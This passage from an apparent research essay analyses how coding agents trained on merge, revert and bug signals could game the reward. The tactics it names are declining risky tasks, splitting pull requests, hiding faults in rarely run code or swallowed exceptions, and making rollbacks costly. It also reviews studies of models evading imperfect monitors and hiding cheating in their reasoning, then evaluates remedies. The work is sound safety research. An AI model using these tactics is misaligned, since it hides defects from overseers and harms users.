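In practice the maintainers merge at most one attempt, so nobody learns which bugs the other seven would have caused. A designer might give those seven a reward of 0. GRPO then scores the merged attempt at +2.65 if it survives and the others at −0.38 each. If the maintainers revert it, the merged attempt scores −2.65 and the others +0.38 each. Any negative reward gives these same scores, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the reward's size. Raising the penalty for a revert from 4 to 10 would therefore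 not change the scores.

When the merged attempt survives, the comparison also discourages the other seven attempts, even if some of them had fewer bugs. When maintainers revert it, the comparison encourages the other seven, even if they all had the same bug. Since most merged changes survive the window, the policy would mainly learn to write changes that reviewers pick.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, argue that comparing attempts makes sense only if their rewards differ because of what the agent did. They trained agents to repair code that would not compile. When the reward depended only on whether the code compiled, the share of attempts that compiled rose early and then fell back, and correct repairs did not become more common. Whether a change is reverted also depends on things other than what the agent did, such as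 when the release went out and who used it.

The alternative is to train on single attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) subtracts from each reward a running estimate of how well the policy usually does on that prompt, since raw rewards make the updates very noisy. It builds the estimate by sampling each prompt several times at the start and returning to it during training. The shop asks for discount codes only once, so a designer would have to estimate the usual reward from similar tasks. If the task was easier than those, the agent's work would look better than it was.

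These rewards also arrive late, and for only a small share of the agent's work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) covers 151,837 units of work that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, did with real users. Only 6% had a record of whether the pull request merged, and 4% had a record of how much of the code survived into the merged version. Reverts and traced bugs come later than either of these and are rarer.

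One approach was to train a second model, called a critic, on the few outcomes available and on signs of trouble in the session, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user. The critic can score any work immediately. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks predicted real outcomes no better than chance.

A critic trained to predict R would remove much of the noise and all of the delay, which are two of the main obstacles to gaming. Edits to rarely executed code look safe in the records it would learn from, so its scores would carry the same exposure bias, and the agent would receive them immediately on every attempt.

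### Ranking the four behaviours

The table ranks the behaviours by how likely training on R would be to produce them. The ranking is a judgement based on the three conditions, and only avoidance has supporting evidence from a deployed agent.

| Behaviour | Does the policy already do it? | Does it pay? | Does the signal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding risky work | Yes, by asking questions or delivering part of a task | Yes, when penalties are high | Yes, declining earns its 0 at once |
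| 2. Splitting or mixing changes | Yes, small pull requests are common | Yes, if rewards add up over pull requests | Yes, each merge can pay at once |
| 3. Rare paths and quiet failures | Yes, in many error handlers | Yes, most of all against a visible crash | Partly, the benefit appears only as missing penalties weeks later |
| 4. Costly rollbacks | Sometimes, as part of a cleanup | Only when it changes the maintainers' decision | Weakly, and often across two pull requests |

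Avoidance seems the most likely of these behaviours because Composer learned two forms of it from users' reactions. Splitting appears after fewer attempts, but the designer can easily prevent it by scoring each task once. Subtler ways to confuse SZZ, such as leaving work in a colleague's file, seem less likely than splitting because their benefit depends on which lines a later fix happens to change.

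Quiet failures could rank higher if training used a critic or a longer window, since either would make the benefit of hiding a fault easier to learn. Making changes hard to roll back ranks last, partly because the MONA experiments suggest that a policy learns a two-step hack only if training credits the earlier step with the later reward.

### Whether users would expose the gaming

Jackson and colleagues' case for training on real users implies that reward gaming would soon be discovered, because each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

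This claim is reasonable for failures that users see. In *SWE-chat (2026)*, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users push back on the agent's output in nearly half of turns. If an agent declines the payment migration, its user will probably object.

Cursor's own cases support the claim less directly. Cursor found through monitoring that Composer was putting off risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints. A company finds this kind of gaming if it already tracks a metric that the gaming changes. With the broken tool calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that contained the evidence.

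The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state. R omits faults that nobody reports, and the argument is weakest for those faults. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes like the swallowed payment timeout. All of them are faulty, but only about 30 lead to a traced bug within 30 days. If the agent made 1,000 live-path fixes instead, about 50 would be faulty, and about 48 would lead to a traced bug. So if the agent shifted from proper fixes to swallowing exceptions, the company would see fewer bug reports and a higher average reward.

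The 30 reports would not look like gaming, either. Each would describe an unpaid order and a handler that caught too much, a mistake that human developers also make. Someone would see the pattern only by comparing many reports and knowing how many changes contained the same handler.

Splitting work into small pull requests and making changes hard to undo lie between these extremes. Users have no reason to complain about five small pull requests, but a count of pull requests per task would show that the agent had started splitting its work. Maintainers learn that a change is hard to undo only when they want to undo it, and they may blame the database.

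Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and to hear from users less often. They argue that feedback should then be clearer, because the user judges a complete result. Clearer feedback would help expose half-finished work, but it would do little to expose a fault in the yearly tax export, which looks complete on the day the agent delivers it.

### Habit and strategy

An agent might hide its faults because it has figured out how the reward works, or because hiding them has become a habit. Training can produce the habit without the agent planning it, as in the example of broad error handlers.

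Gui tested whether models would still search for an existing fix when none was available. Nine models received 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with all later commits removed from the git history and the network blocked. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched anyway, looking through branches, then git's internal storage, then the whole disk. Claude Opus 4.8 only inspected installed packages on a task about the build system, which is an ordinary step in that kind of work.

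Gui calls the searching a "learned shortcut" that the models acquired in training environments where answers leaked. This fits how persistent the behaviour is, but Gui did not observe how the companies trained the models. Some of the searching also looks deliberate. On a Linux task, one DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at an earlier commit, then looked for commits that the copy might have left behind.

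A model's reasoning is a poor guide to which explanation is right. In the models that Hu and colleagues trained on documents about the exploits, the reasoning hid or excused the cheating in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma. In the experiments where the prompt described the exploits, one model could still identify the tricks as cheating when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

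The agent's intent affects neither the incentive nor the harm. R gives the same reward for the swallowed timeout whether the agent meant to hide the unpaid orders or acted out of habit, and the shop loses the same amount of money. Intent matters more once the designer changes the reward. An agent that plans around the reward may change its behaviour as soon as it learns of the new rule, while a habit can continue until further training removes it.

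## Reward designs that reduce the incentive

A designer who expects an agent to game R can change the reward before training starts. The six changes below affect different steps between a defect and its penalty, but each still leaves the agent some way to earn more without writing better code. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use the discovery model's 30-day window and penalty of 10.

### Weighting each defect by its chance of discovery

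R undercounts defects in rarely used code because few of them surface in time. The designer can compensate by making each one that does surface count for more, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Let e be the chance that people find and trace a defect within the window, and ê the designer's estimate of that chance. A merged change then earns

1 − c × D/ê

where D is 1 if people find a defect and 0 if they do not.

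On the rare path e is about 0.03, so each defect found there counts as about 34 defects, and its penalty is 338 instead of 10. The average reward for the rare-path edit falls from 0.94 to −1.00, compared with 0.50 for the busy-path edit. An unlimited window would give the same average rewards.

Search engines face a similar problem when they learn from clicks. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) starts from the assumption that people click a result only if they have looked at it and find it relevant, so a good result far down the page collects few clicks. Dividing each click by the estimated chance that the user looked corrects for this, and the paper proves that the correction has no bias when the estimates are accurate. For R, the average reward with an inaccurate estimate is 1 − c × p × e/ê:

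| Estimate for the rare path | Weight on a found defect | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 68 | −3.00 |
| Correct | 34 | −1.00 |
| Twice the true value | 17 | 0.00 |
| The busy path's value, 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.94 |

In the last row the repair has no effect, and an agent may be able to cause that outcome. If the designer estimates exposure by counting how often code runs, the agent could add a nightly job that calls the shop's tax export with an empty list of orders. The export would then run every day without receiving the inputs that make it fail. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), which uses the same weighting for online advertising, requires a separate reference model to estimate the weights. For R, the estimate should also come from data that the agent's own code cannot change, such as records of customers'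 requests.

Even a correct estimate gives a very noisy reward. In a batch of 100 rare-path edits, about 20 are faulty, but there is a 55% chance that nobody finds any of the faults within 30 days, and the batch's average reward is then 1. If somebody finds exactly one fault, the average drops to −2.4. Assuming as before that the policy chooses the rare path in 10% of attempts, training needs about 12,000 attempts to detect that the rare path is worse. Under the original R, it needs about 250 to learn that the rare path is better.

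A common way to reduce the noise is to cap the weights. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), a study of price data, caps them at the 95th percentile. With a cap of 10, the rare-path edit earns 0.41 on average, still slightly less than the busy-path edit, but the edit on the very rare path earns 0.94 again. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) instead blends each item's estimate with one for the whole collection. In a codebase, that would pull a neglected file's estimate towards the project's average, weakening the correction where R needs it most.

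Weighting the penalty for found defects does not help in two cases. If nobody would ever report a certain kind of defect, there is no penalty to multiply. And if training uses GRPO and only one attempt in each group merges, the weight has no effect, because GRPO then cancels the size of any penalty.

### Creating exposure before paying

A designer can also make defects more likely to be found by searching for them before assigning the reward. Fuzzing runs the code on many automatically generated inputs. Traffic replay sends copies of customers' past requests to the new code. Fault injection causes failures on purpose, for instance by making the payment provider time out. In an audit, a person or another model examines a change closely.

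These methods don't have to be very powerful to change the ranking. If fuzzing made the rare-path defect appear about once in 125 days, the rare path would earn no more than the busy path within a 30-day window.

The effect of auditing randomly chosen changes is the easiest to calculate. If auditors examine 10% of merged changes and find 80% of the defects in them, a given defect has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 chance of being found in an audit. The rare-path defect then escapes both users and auditors with probability 0.97 × 0.92 ≈ 0.89, so auditing raises its chance of discovery from 0.03 to about 0.11.

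| Change | No audits | 10% audited | 30% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy-path edit or live-path payment fix | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Rare-path edit | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Very rare path or disabled option | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Caught payment exception | 0.70 | −0.07 | −1.62 |

Auditing 10% of changes makes the caught exception a bad choice, because that change is certain to be faulty. The rare path still earns more than the busy path until auditors examine about 27% of changes. Auditing about 30% makes even code that never runs a bad choice. A longer window, by contrast, always left some code that ran too rarely for its defects to appear in time.

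Audits also avoid the weaknesses of SZZ, because an auditor who finds a fault already knows which change contains it. The penalty applies whether the maintainers revert the change, fix it or leave it alone.

Auditing 30% of all changes may cost too much. The designer sets the audit rate and so knows the exact chance of an audit, which makes weighting more reliable. If training counts only defects found in audits and penalizes each by 10/0.08 = 125, the average reward is 0.50 on the busy path and −1.00 on the rare path. Detecting the difference takes about 4,500 attempts instead of 12,000. But the large penalty also magnifies false alarms. If auditors wrongly report a fault in 5% of clean changes, each clean change loses 0.63 on average, and the agent would do better to decline even careful work on the busy path.

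The agent must not be able to tell which changes auditors will examine, or it could be careful only with those. It can also learn which defects auditors miss. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, so an agent trained with a fuzzer as its auditor would still gain by silently returning a wrong value. Fault injection would expose the swallowed payment timeout only if the test also compared the shop's orders with the provider's charges.

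Another drawback of created exposure is that it gives weight to defects users would never encounter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on the tool's random inputs and does not show how people use the software. A designer who wants to penalize harm would still have to judge how much each discovered defect matters.

### Scoring the assigned task

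If a whole task, including later repairs, gets a single score, an agent gains nothing by splitting it, as long as someone else defines the task. The penalty then applies to the whole task instead of its parts, but the chance of discovering a defect stays the same.

Assignment can also weaken the incentive to avoid difficult work. Before the agent sees the task, the person assigning it states its value v and the harm h if it goes wrong. A completed task that survives the window earns v, a penalized one earns −h, and a declined or incomplete one earns 0. On average, an attempt earns

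(1 − q) × v − q × h

The payment migration, with v = 20, h = 20 and q = 0.30, now earns 8 on average. The risky database rename, with v = 1, h = 50 and q = 0.28, earns −13.3. The agent therefore attempts the migration and declines the rename. No single abstention penalty could produce both choices. Moving only the new charges to the new provider earns nothing, because the person who assigned the migration does not accept that partial work as complete.

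This repair relies on that person's judgement, which the agent can influence. The agent might ask whether customers' saved cards "really need" to move in this release, and the maintainer might agree to leave them for later. If the saved cards then become a new task, the agent can earn a second reward for the work it left out, or leave the risk to a colleague. Counting follow-up work as part of the original task would limit the agent's ability to earn that second reward. The agent can still choose where to put its code within a task, including on a rare path or behind a disabled option. Training also receives less feedback, because five pull requests now produce one score.

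### Rehearsing the rollback

To stop an agent from gaining by making its changes hard to undo, the designer can measure the cost of undoing them before the merge:

1. Copy the system, with a recent sample of its data.
2. Apply the change and run realistic traffic, so that new kinds of data accumulate, such as orders with two discount codes.
3. Have a maintainer or a different agent undo the change.
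4. Check that the old tests pass, that no order has lost data and that other features still work.
5. Record the hours of work as K, and subtract k × K from the reward.

In the discount-code example, deleting the old column raised K from 2 to 6 hours and the average reward from −0.2 to 1. A charge of k = 0.3 an hour cancels this gain of 1.2, and any higher charge gives keeping the column the higher average reward.

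The rehearsal measures K on the day of the merge, but K can rise afterwards. If the agent deletes the column in a second pull request two days later, the designer has to rehearse undoing both together. Work that other people build on the change also raises K, and no test before the merge can include that work.

A penalty for K also discourages legitimate work that nobody should be able to undo, such as deleting customer records to comply with a privacy law. The person assigning the task could exempt those steps. The penalty also favors disabling the payment option, since switching it off takes seconds. No known public study has tested a rollback penalty in training, so its effect is predicted from the arithmetic.

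### Crediting disclosure

The designer can reward the agent for reporting a defect instead of relying on others to notice it. The closest evidence comes from *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), which tested coding agents on nine programming tasks with faulty checkers that rejected valid solutions or contained wrong test data. Agents could cheat by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files. Some agents also had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting the problem to an independent authority, and some had a written policy that prohibited these forms of cheating.

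Eight recent models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 attempts per condition:

| Condition | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% |

The cheating rate was therefore lowest with both the channel and the policy. Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when both were in place, and the remaining cases all came from the two Gemini models. The share of problems solved did not change significantly (50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both). Agents filed 154 reports and correctly identified the fault in 153.

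Across all conditions, the models' visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests in 44.3% of attempts, but their final answers mentioned one in only 11.8%, although they could have done so in any condition. Gomez concludes that how a reporting channel is designed matters as much as whether it exists. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests.

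The experiment differs from R in two important ways. Gomez trained nothing, so the experiment shows how finished models respond to a channel but not what a reward for reports would teach them. The agents also reported faults in someone else's tests, whereas R depends on reports of faults in their own code, which they often fail to foresee. The sample was also small, with only nine problems, and cheating rates without any intervention ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

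OpenAI has suggested rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Gomez reports that OpenAI reviewed a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and identified difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one contributing pattern. An undated forum post, *reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation*, makes a similar, untested proposal, but adds a judge to check the agent's report. If the agent's own demonstration fails, a second model trained to exploit tests tries to carry out the hack the agent described.

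Under R, the size of the credit for reporting a defect matters. An agent that knows of a rare-path defect and hides it earns 0.70 on average, while a change without a defect earns 1. If an agent receives a total reward between 0.70 and 1 for reporting a defect it cannot repair, it earns more than by hiding the defect but less than by writing sound code. If the credit were added to the merge reward instead, the agent could plant a small bug, report it and earn more than 1.

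On the very rare path, hiding the defect earns 0.97, so a credit would have to fall between 0.97 and 1. If users would never report the defect, hiding it earns 1 and no credit would work. Audits widen the range again. If 10% of changes are audited, hiding a known defect earns at most 0.20, even in code that never runs, so a credit of 0.5 would be enough.

Credit for reporting a fault should require a specific claim that someone can check, ideally with a test that fails. Otherwise the agent could add "this change may contain errors" to every pull request. It could also collect credit for trivial faults, or report a difficulty as a reason not to finish the task. In settings with several agents, the check has to be independent of the reporting agent, because Gomez cites work in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

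### Keeping reverts and defects out of training

The designer can also train the agent only on other signals, such as tests and reviewers' judgements, and use reverts and defects to decide which version to release. The agent then gains no reward by hiding a fault, because reverts and defects don't affect its training. MONA also withholds later outcomes from training, but this design still uses them to check the agent.

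*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an undated post on the Alignment Forum, argues for treating the two uses differently. It concerns tests for misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned system. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but that a small change to a misaligned system is enough to make it pass.

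- If developers train systems to pass the test, most misaligned ones probably learn to pass it. A pass then provides almost no information, and the chance that a passing system is aligned stays near 10%.
- If developers train without the test, discard systems that fail it and try another method, a passing system has a 50% chance of being aligned. Out of 100 systems, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass.

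The first figure is a judgement about how training behaves, as the post acknowledges, and the second follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule. The gain also depends on some of the candidates being aligned. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader objected that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that no fixed line separates the two uses, and that some measures are more useful in training and others when held in reserve.

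Using reverts and defects only to choose the best of eight versions of a coding agent discards most of the information in them, because the outcomes inform one decision, whereas an agent trained on them can learn from the outcome of every change. Even for that one decision, a company needs about 3,100 merged changes from each version to tell one with defects in 4.5% of its changes from one with defects in 3.5%. It then has to wait for the period for counting reverts and defects to end, and a company that updates its model every five hours would have replaced both versions by then.

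Selecting versions more often would bring the incentive back. If a company automatically kept the better of two versions every few hours, the repeated selection would act as a slow form of training. The held-out record also still has an exposure bias, because a version that happens to prefer rarely used code paths will look safer even though nothing in training pushed it there. This suggests that if a designer has to hold out one measure, audits are a better choice than reverts, because an audit's chance of finding a defect does not depend on how often customers use the code.

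If only the merge term M remains in training, splitting still pays, so the designer would still have to score whole tasks.

### Penalties and filters with an imperfect monitor

A record of reverts and traced bugs works like a monitor that detects some faults and consistently misses others. Several experiments have tested training with such a monitor, using it either to penalize bad attempts or to filter them out of the training data.

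Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat in several ways. Their monitor could detect cheating only when the model replaced the test with a trivial one. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model never used trivial tests, so an observer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that it was honest. But in about 26% of attempts it cheated by removing a constraint from the checker. The size of the penalty made little difference.

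Ward and colleagues found that filtering did no better than penalties in six small test environments. Averaged over the six, models trained with either still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor missed. In one environment, a model answered simple questions, such as what color a banana is, and earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", and a model trained with a penalty settled on that word. The researchers deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how often.

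Penalties work better when the monitor catches all cheating. In the original Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues penalized cheating using true labels of when the models cheated. This reduced the cheating rate to below 20%, with larger penalties working better than smaller ones, and the models could still solve the puzzles. Nobody has such labels for defects in merged code.

The pattern of a monitor's errors may matter more than their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests, repeating each set-up with ten random seeds. When the penalties came from a language-model judge, or from a probe that reads the model's internal activity, the model still cheated in most runs. Artificial monitors that were right 70%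 or 90% of the time, but made their errors at random, matched or beat these realistic monitors. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors. The errors in R are not random, because they concentrate in rare paths and quiet failures.

The models trained against the judge learned to add reassuring text. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of cheating answers, up from 5% without monitoring. The added text also reduced accuracy by 30 to 34% for judges not used in training.

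Wong and colleagues also compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged attempts from training. Screening stopped the model from changing its internal activity to fool the probe, but the model still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges. Weak penalties did not stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed more of it but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up returning only wrong answers.

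A penalty for cheating can work if the monitor is hard to evade. *hacktrace* (2026) subtracted a graded monitor score from the reward for passing visible tests. Late in longer training runs at full penalty strength, models penalized using its monitor did not cheat and passed honestly in 21.3% of attempts, while models penalized using a monitor based on self-reports cheated in 50.9%. At half strength, however, the *hacktrace* monitor did worse than the self-report monitor.

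For R, filtering would mean dropping a change from training when maintainers revert it or trace a defect to it. A found defect on either path would then lower the agent's reward by 1 instead of 10, and the rare path's advantage over the busy path would shrink from 0.42 to 0.04. But the reward should encourage the agent to write fewer defects, and the benefit of halving them on the busy path would shrink in the same proportion, from 0.24 to 0.02. Cursor's broken tool calls also show that an agent can use a filter to escape penalties altogether.

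Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor to decide where the model stores what it learns. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the "forget" set, while all others update both. After training, the developers delete the forget set. The reward doesn't depend on the monitor, so evading the monitor doesn't increase the reward. On the arithmetic puzzles, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the forget set was deleted, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

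A designer could flag reverted and faulty changes in the same way. The method relies on the model applying what it learns from detected faults to undetected ones, which the paper says can fail. It is unclear whether swallowing exceptions on busy code paths, where people notice, is similar enough to swallowing them on rare paths for the learning to carry over. A 30-day wait for each flag would also complicate training.

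### Matching repairs to behaviours

The table shows how each repair would affect the four behaviours if the designer used it alone. The entries are judgements based on the calculations and experiments in this section.

| Repair | Avoiding risky work | Splitting or mixing changes | Rare paths and quiet failures | Costly rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by discovery chance | Worse | No effect | Removes the gain if estimates are right | No effect |
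| Random audits | Worse | Helps when SZZ would miss the fault | Reduces it; removes it at about 30% | Reduces it |
| Score assigned tasks | Reduces it if tasks carry values | Removes the gain from splitting | Helps only with the choice of task | No effect |
| Rehearse rollback | Worse for irreversible work | Reduces bundling | May favor disabled options | Reduces it |
| Credit disclosure | May reward stopping early | Little effect | Helps with defects the agent knows about | Little effect |
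| Hold out reverts and defects | Removes the penalty's effect | Splitting still pays | Removes the gain | Removes the gain |

Weighting and audits make an agent more likely to avoid tasks because they raise the size or chance of a penalty. Assigning tasks with stated values counters this. A design that scores assigned tasks, audits a random sample, credits disclosure and includes a rollback rehearsal for changes to stored data would therefore address more kinds of gaming than any one of these measures alone. Each measure still depends on someone's judgement about value, completeness or harm.

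### An experiment with seeded defects and known exposure

Researchers can measure how well these reward designs work in a simulation if they plant the defects and control how often the code runs. The simulation is needed because nobody knows how many defects people have missed in real projects.

The researchers would build copies of several working applications, such as the online shop, and write a few hundred tasks that each allow more than one solution. Each task would contain a deliberate trap, where an obvious solution introduces a known defect, such as a missing check for repeated discount codes. A hidden test would detect each defect regardless of how often customers use the affected code. Simulated customers would visit every path at a fixed rate, which would make λ known, and a simulated clock would compress the 30-day window into minutes. Simulated maintainers would report, fix and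 trace defects with set probabilities.

The main comparison would use the same starting model and tasks but change the penalty and what triggers it:

| Training condition | Busy-path reward | Rare-path reward | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | None |
| Penalty of 10 for defects found by users | 0.52 | 0.94 | Towards rare paths |
| Penalty of 10 for every defect | 0.50 | −1.00 | Away from rare paths |
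| Penalty of 10 for user-found defects, with 10% audits | 0.52 | 0.79 | Towards rare paths, more slowly |

An agent that responds to R should shift in opposite directions under the second and third conditions, while a habit should hardly change. Running the same two conditions with penalties of 1 and 4 would show whether the shift grows with the penalty. Inverse weighting, filtering, and disclosure credit combined with audits would each need another training condition, bringing the total to eleven.

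For each condition, the researchers would record how often the edited code runs, hidden-test failures (loud and silent), pull requests per task, tasks declined or cut short, and the hours needed to undo each change.

They would also need to plant known defects in some finished changes, to measure what share of them the auditors and SZZ catch. Human reviewers should examine a random sample of the agent's work, since the agent will also make kinds of mistakes that the planted defects don't cover.

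Deng and colleagues found that chance affects when a model starts to cheat, so each condition needs several runs. With ten random seeds per condition, the number Wong and colleagues used, eleven conditions make 110 runs. Deng and colleagues used roughly 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs on short programming puzzles, which suggests that 110 similar runs would take about 3,000. Tasks in whole repositories would take considerably more.

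The researchers would also have to switch off GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which could otherwise hide the differences between penalties.

If rewards rose but hidden mistakes did not fall, that would again suggest gaming. If the agent's edits did not shift towards rare paths even at a penalty of 10, the prediction from R's accounting would be wrong for that model and length of training.
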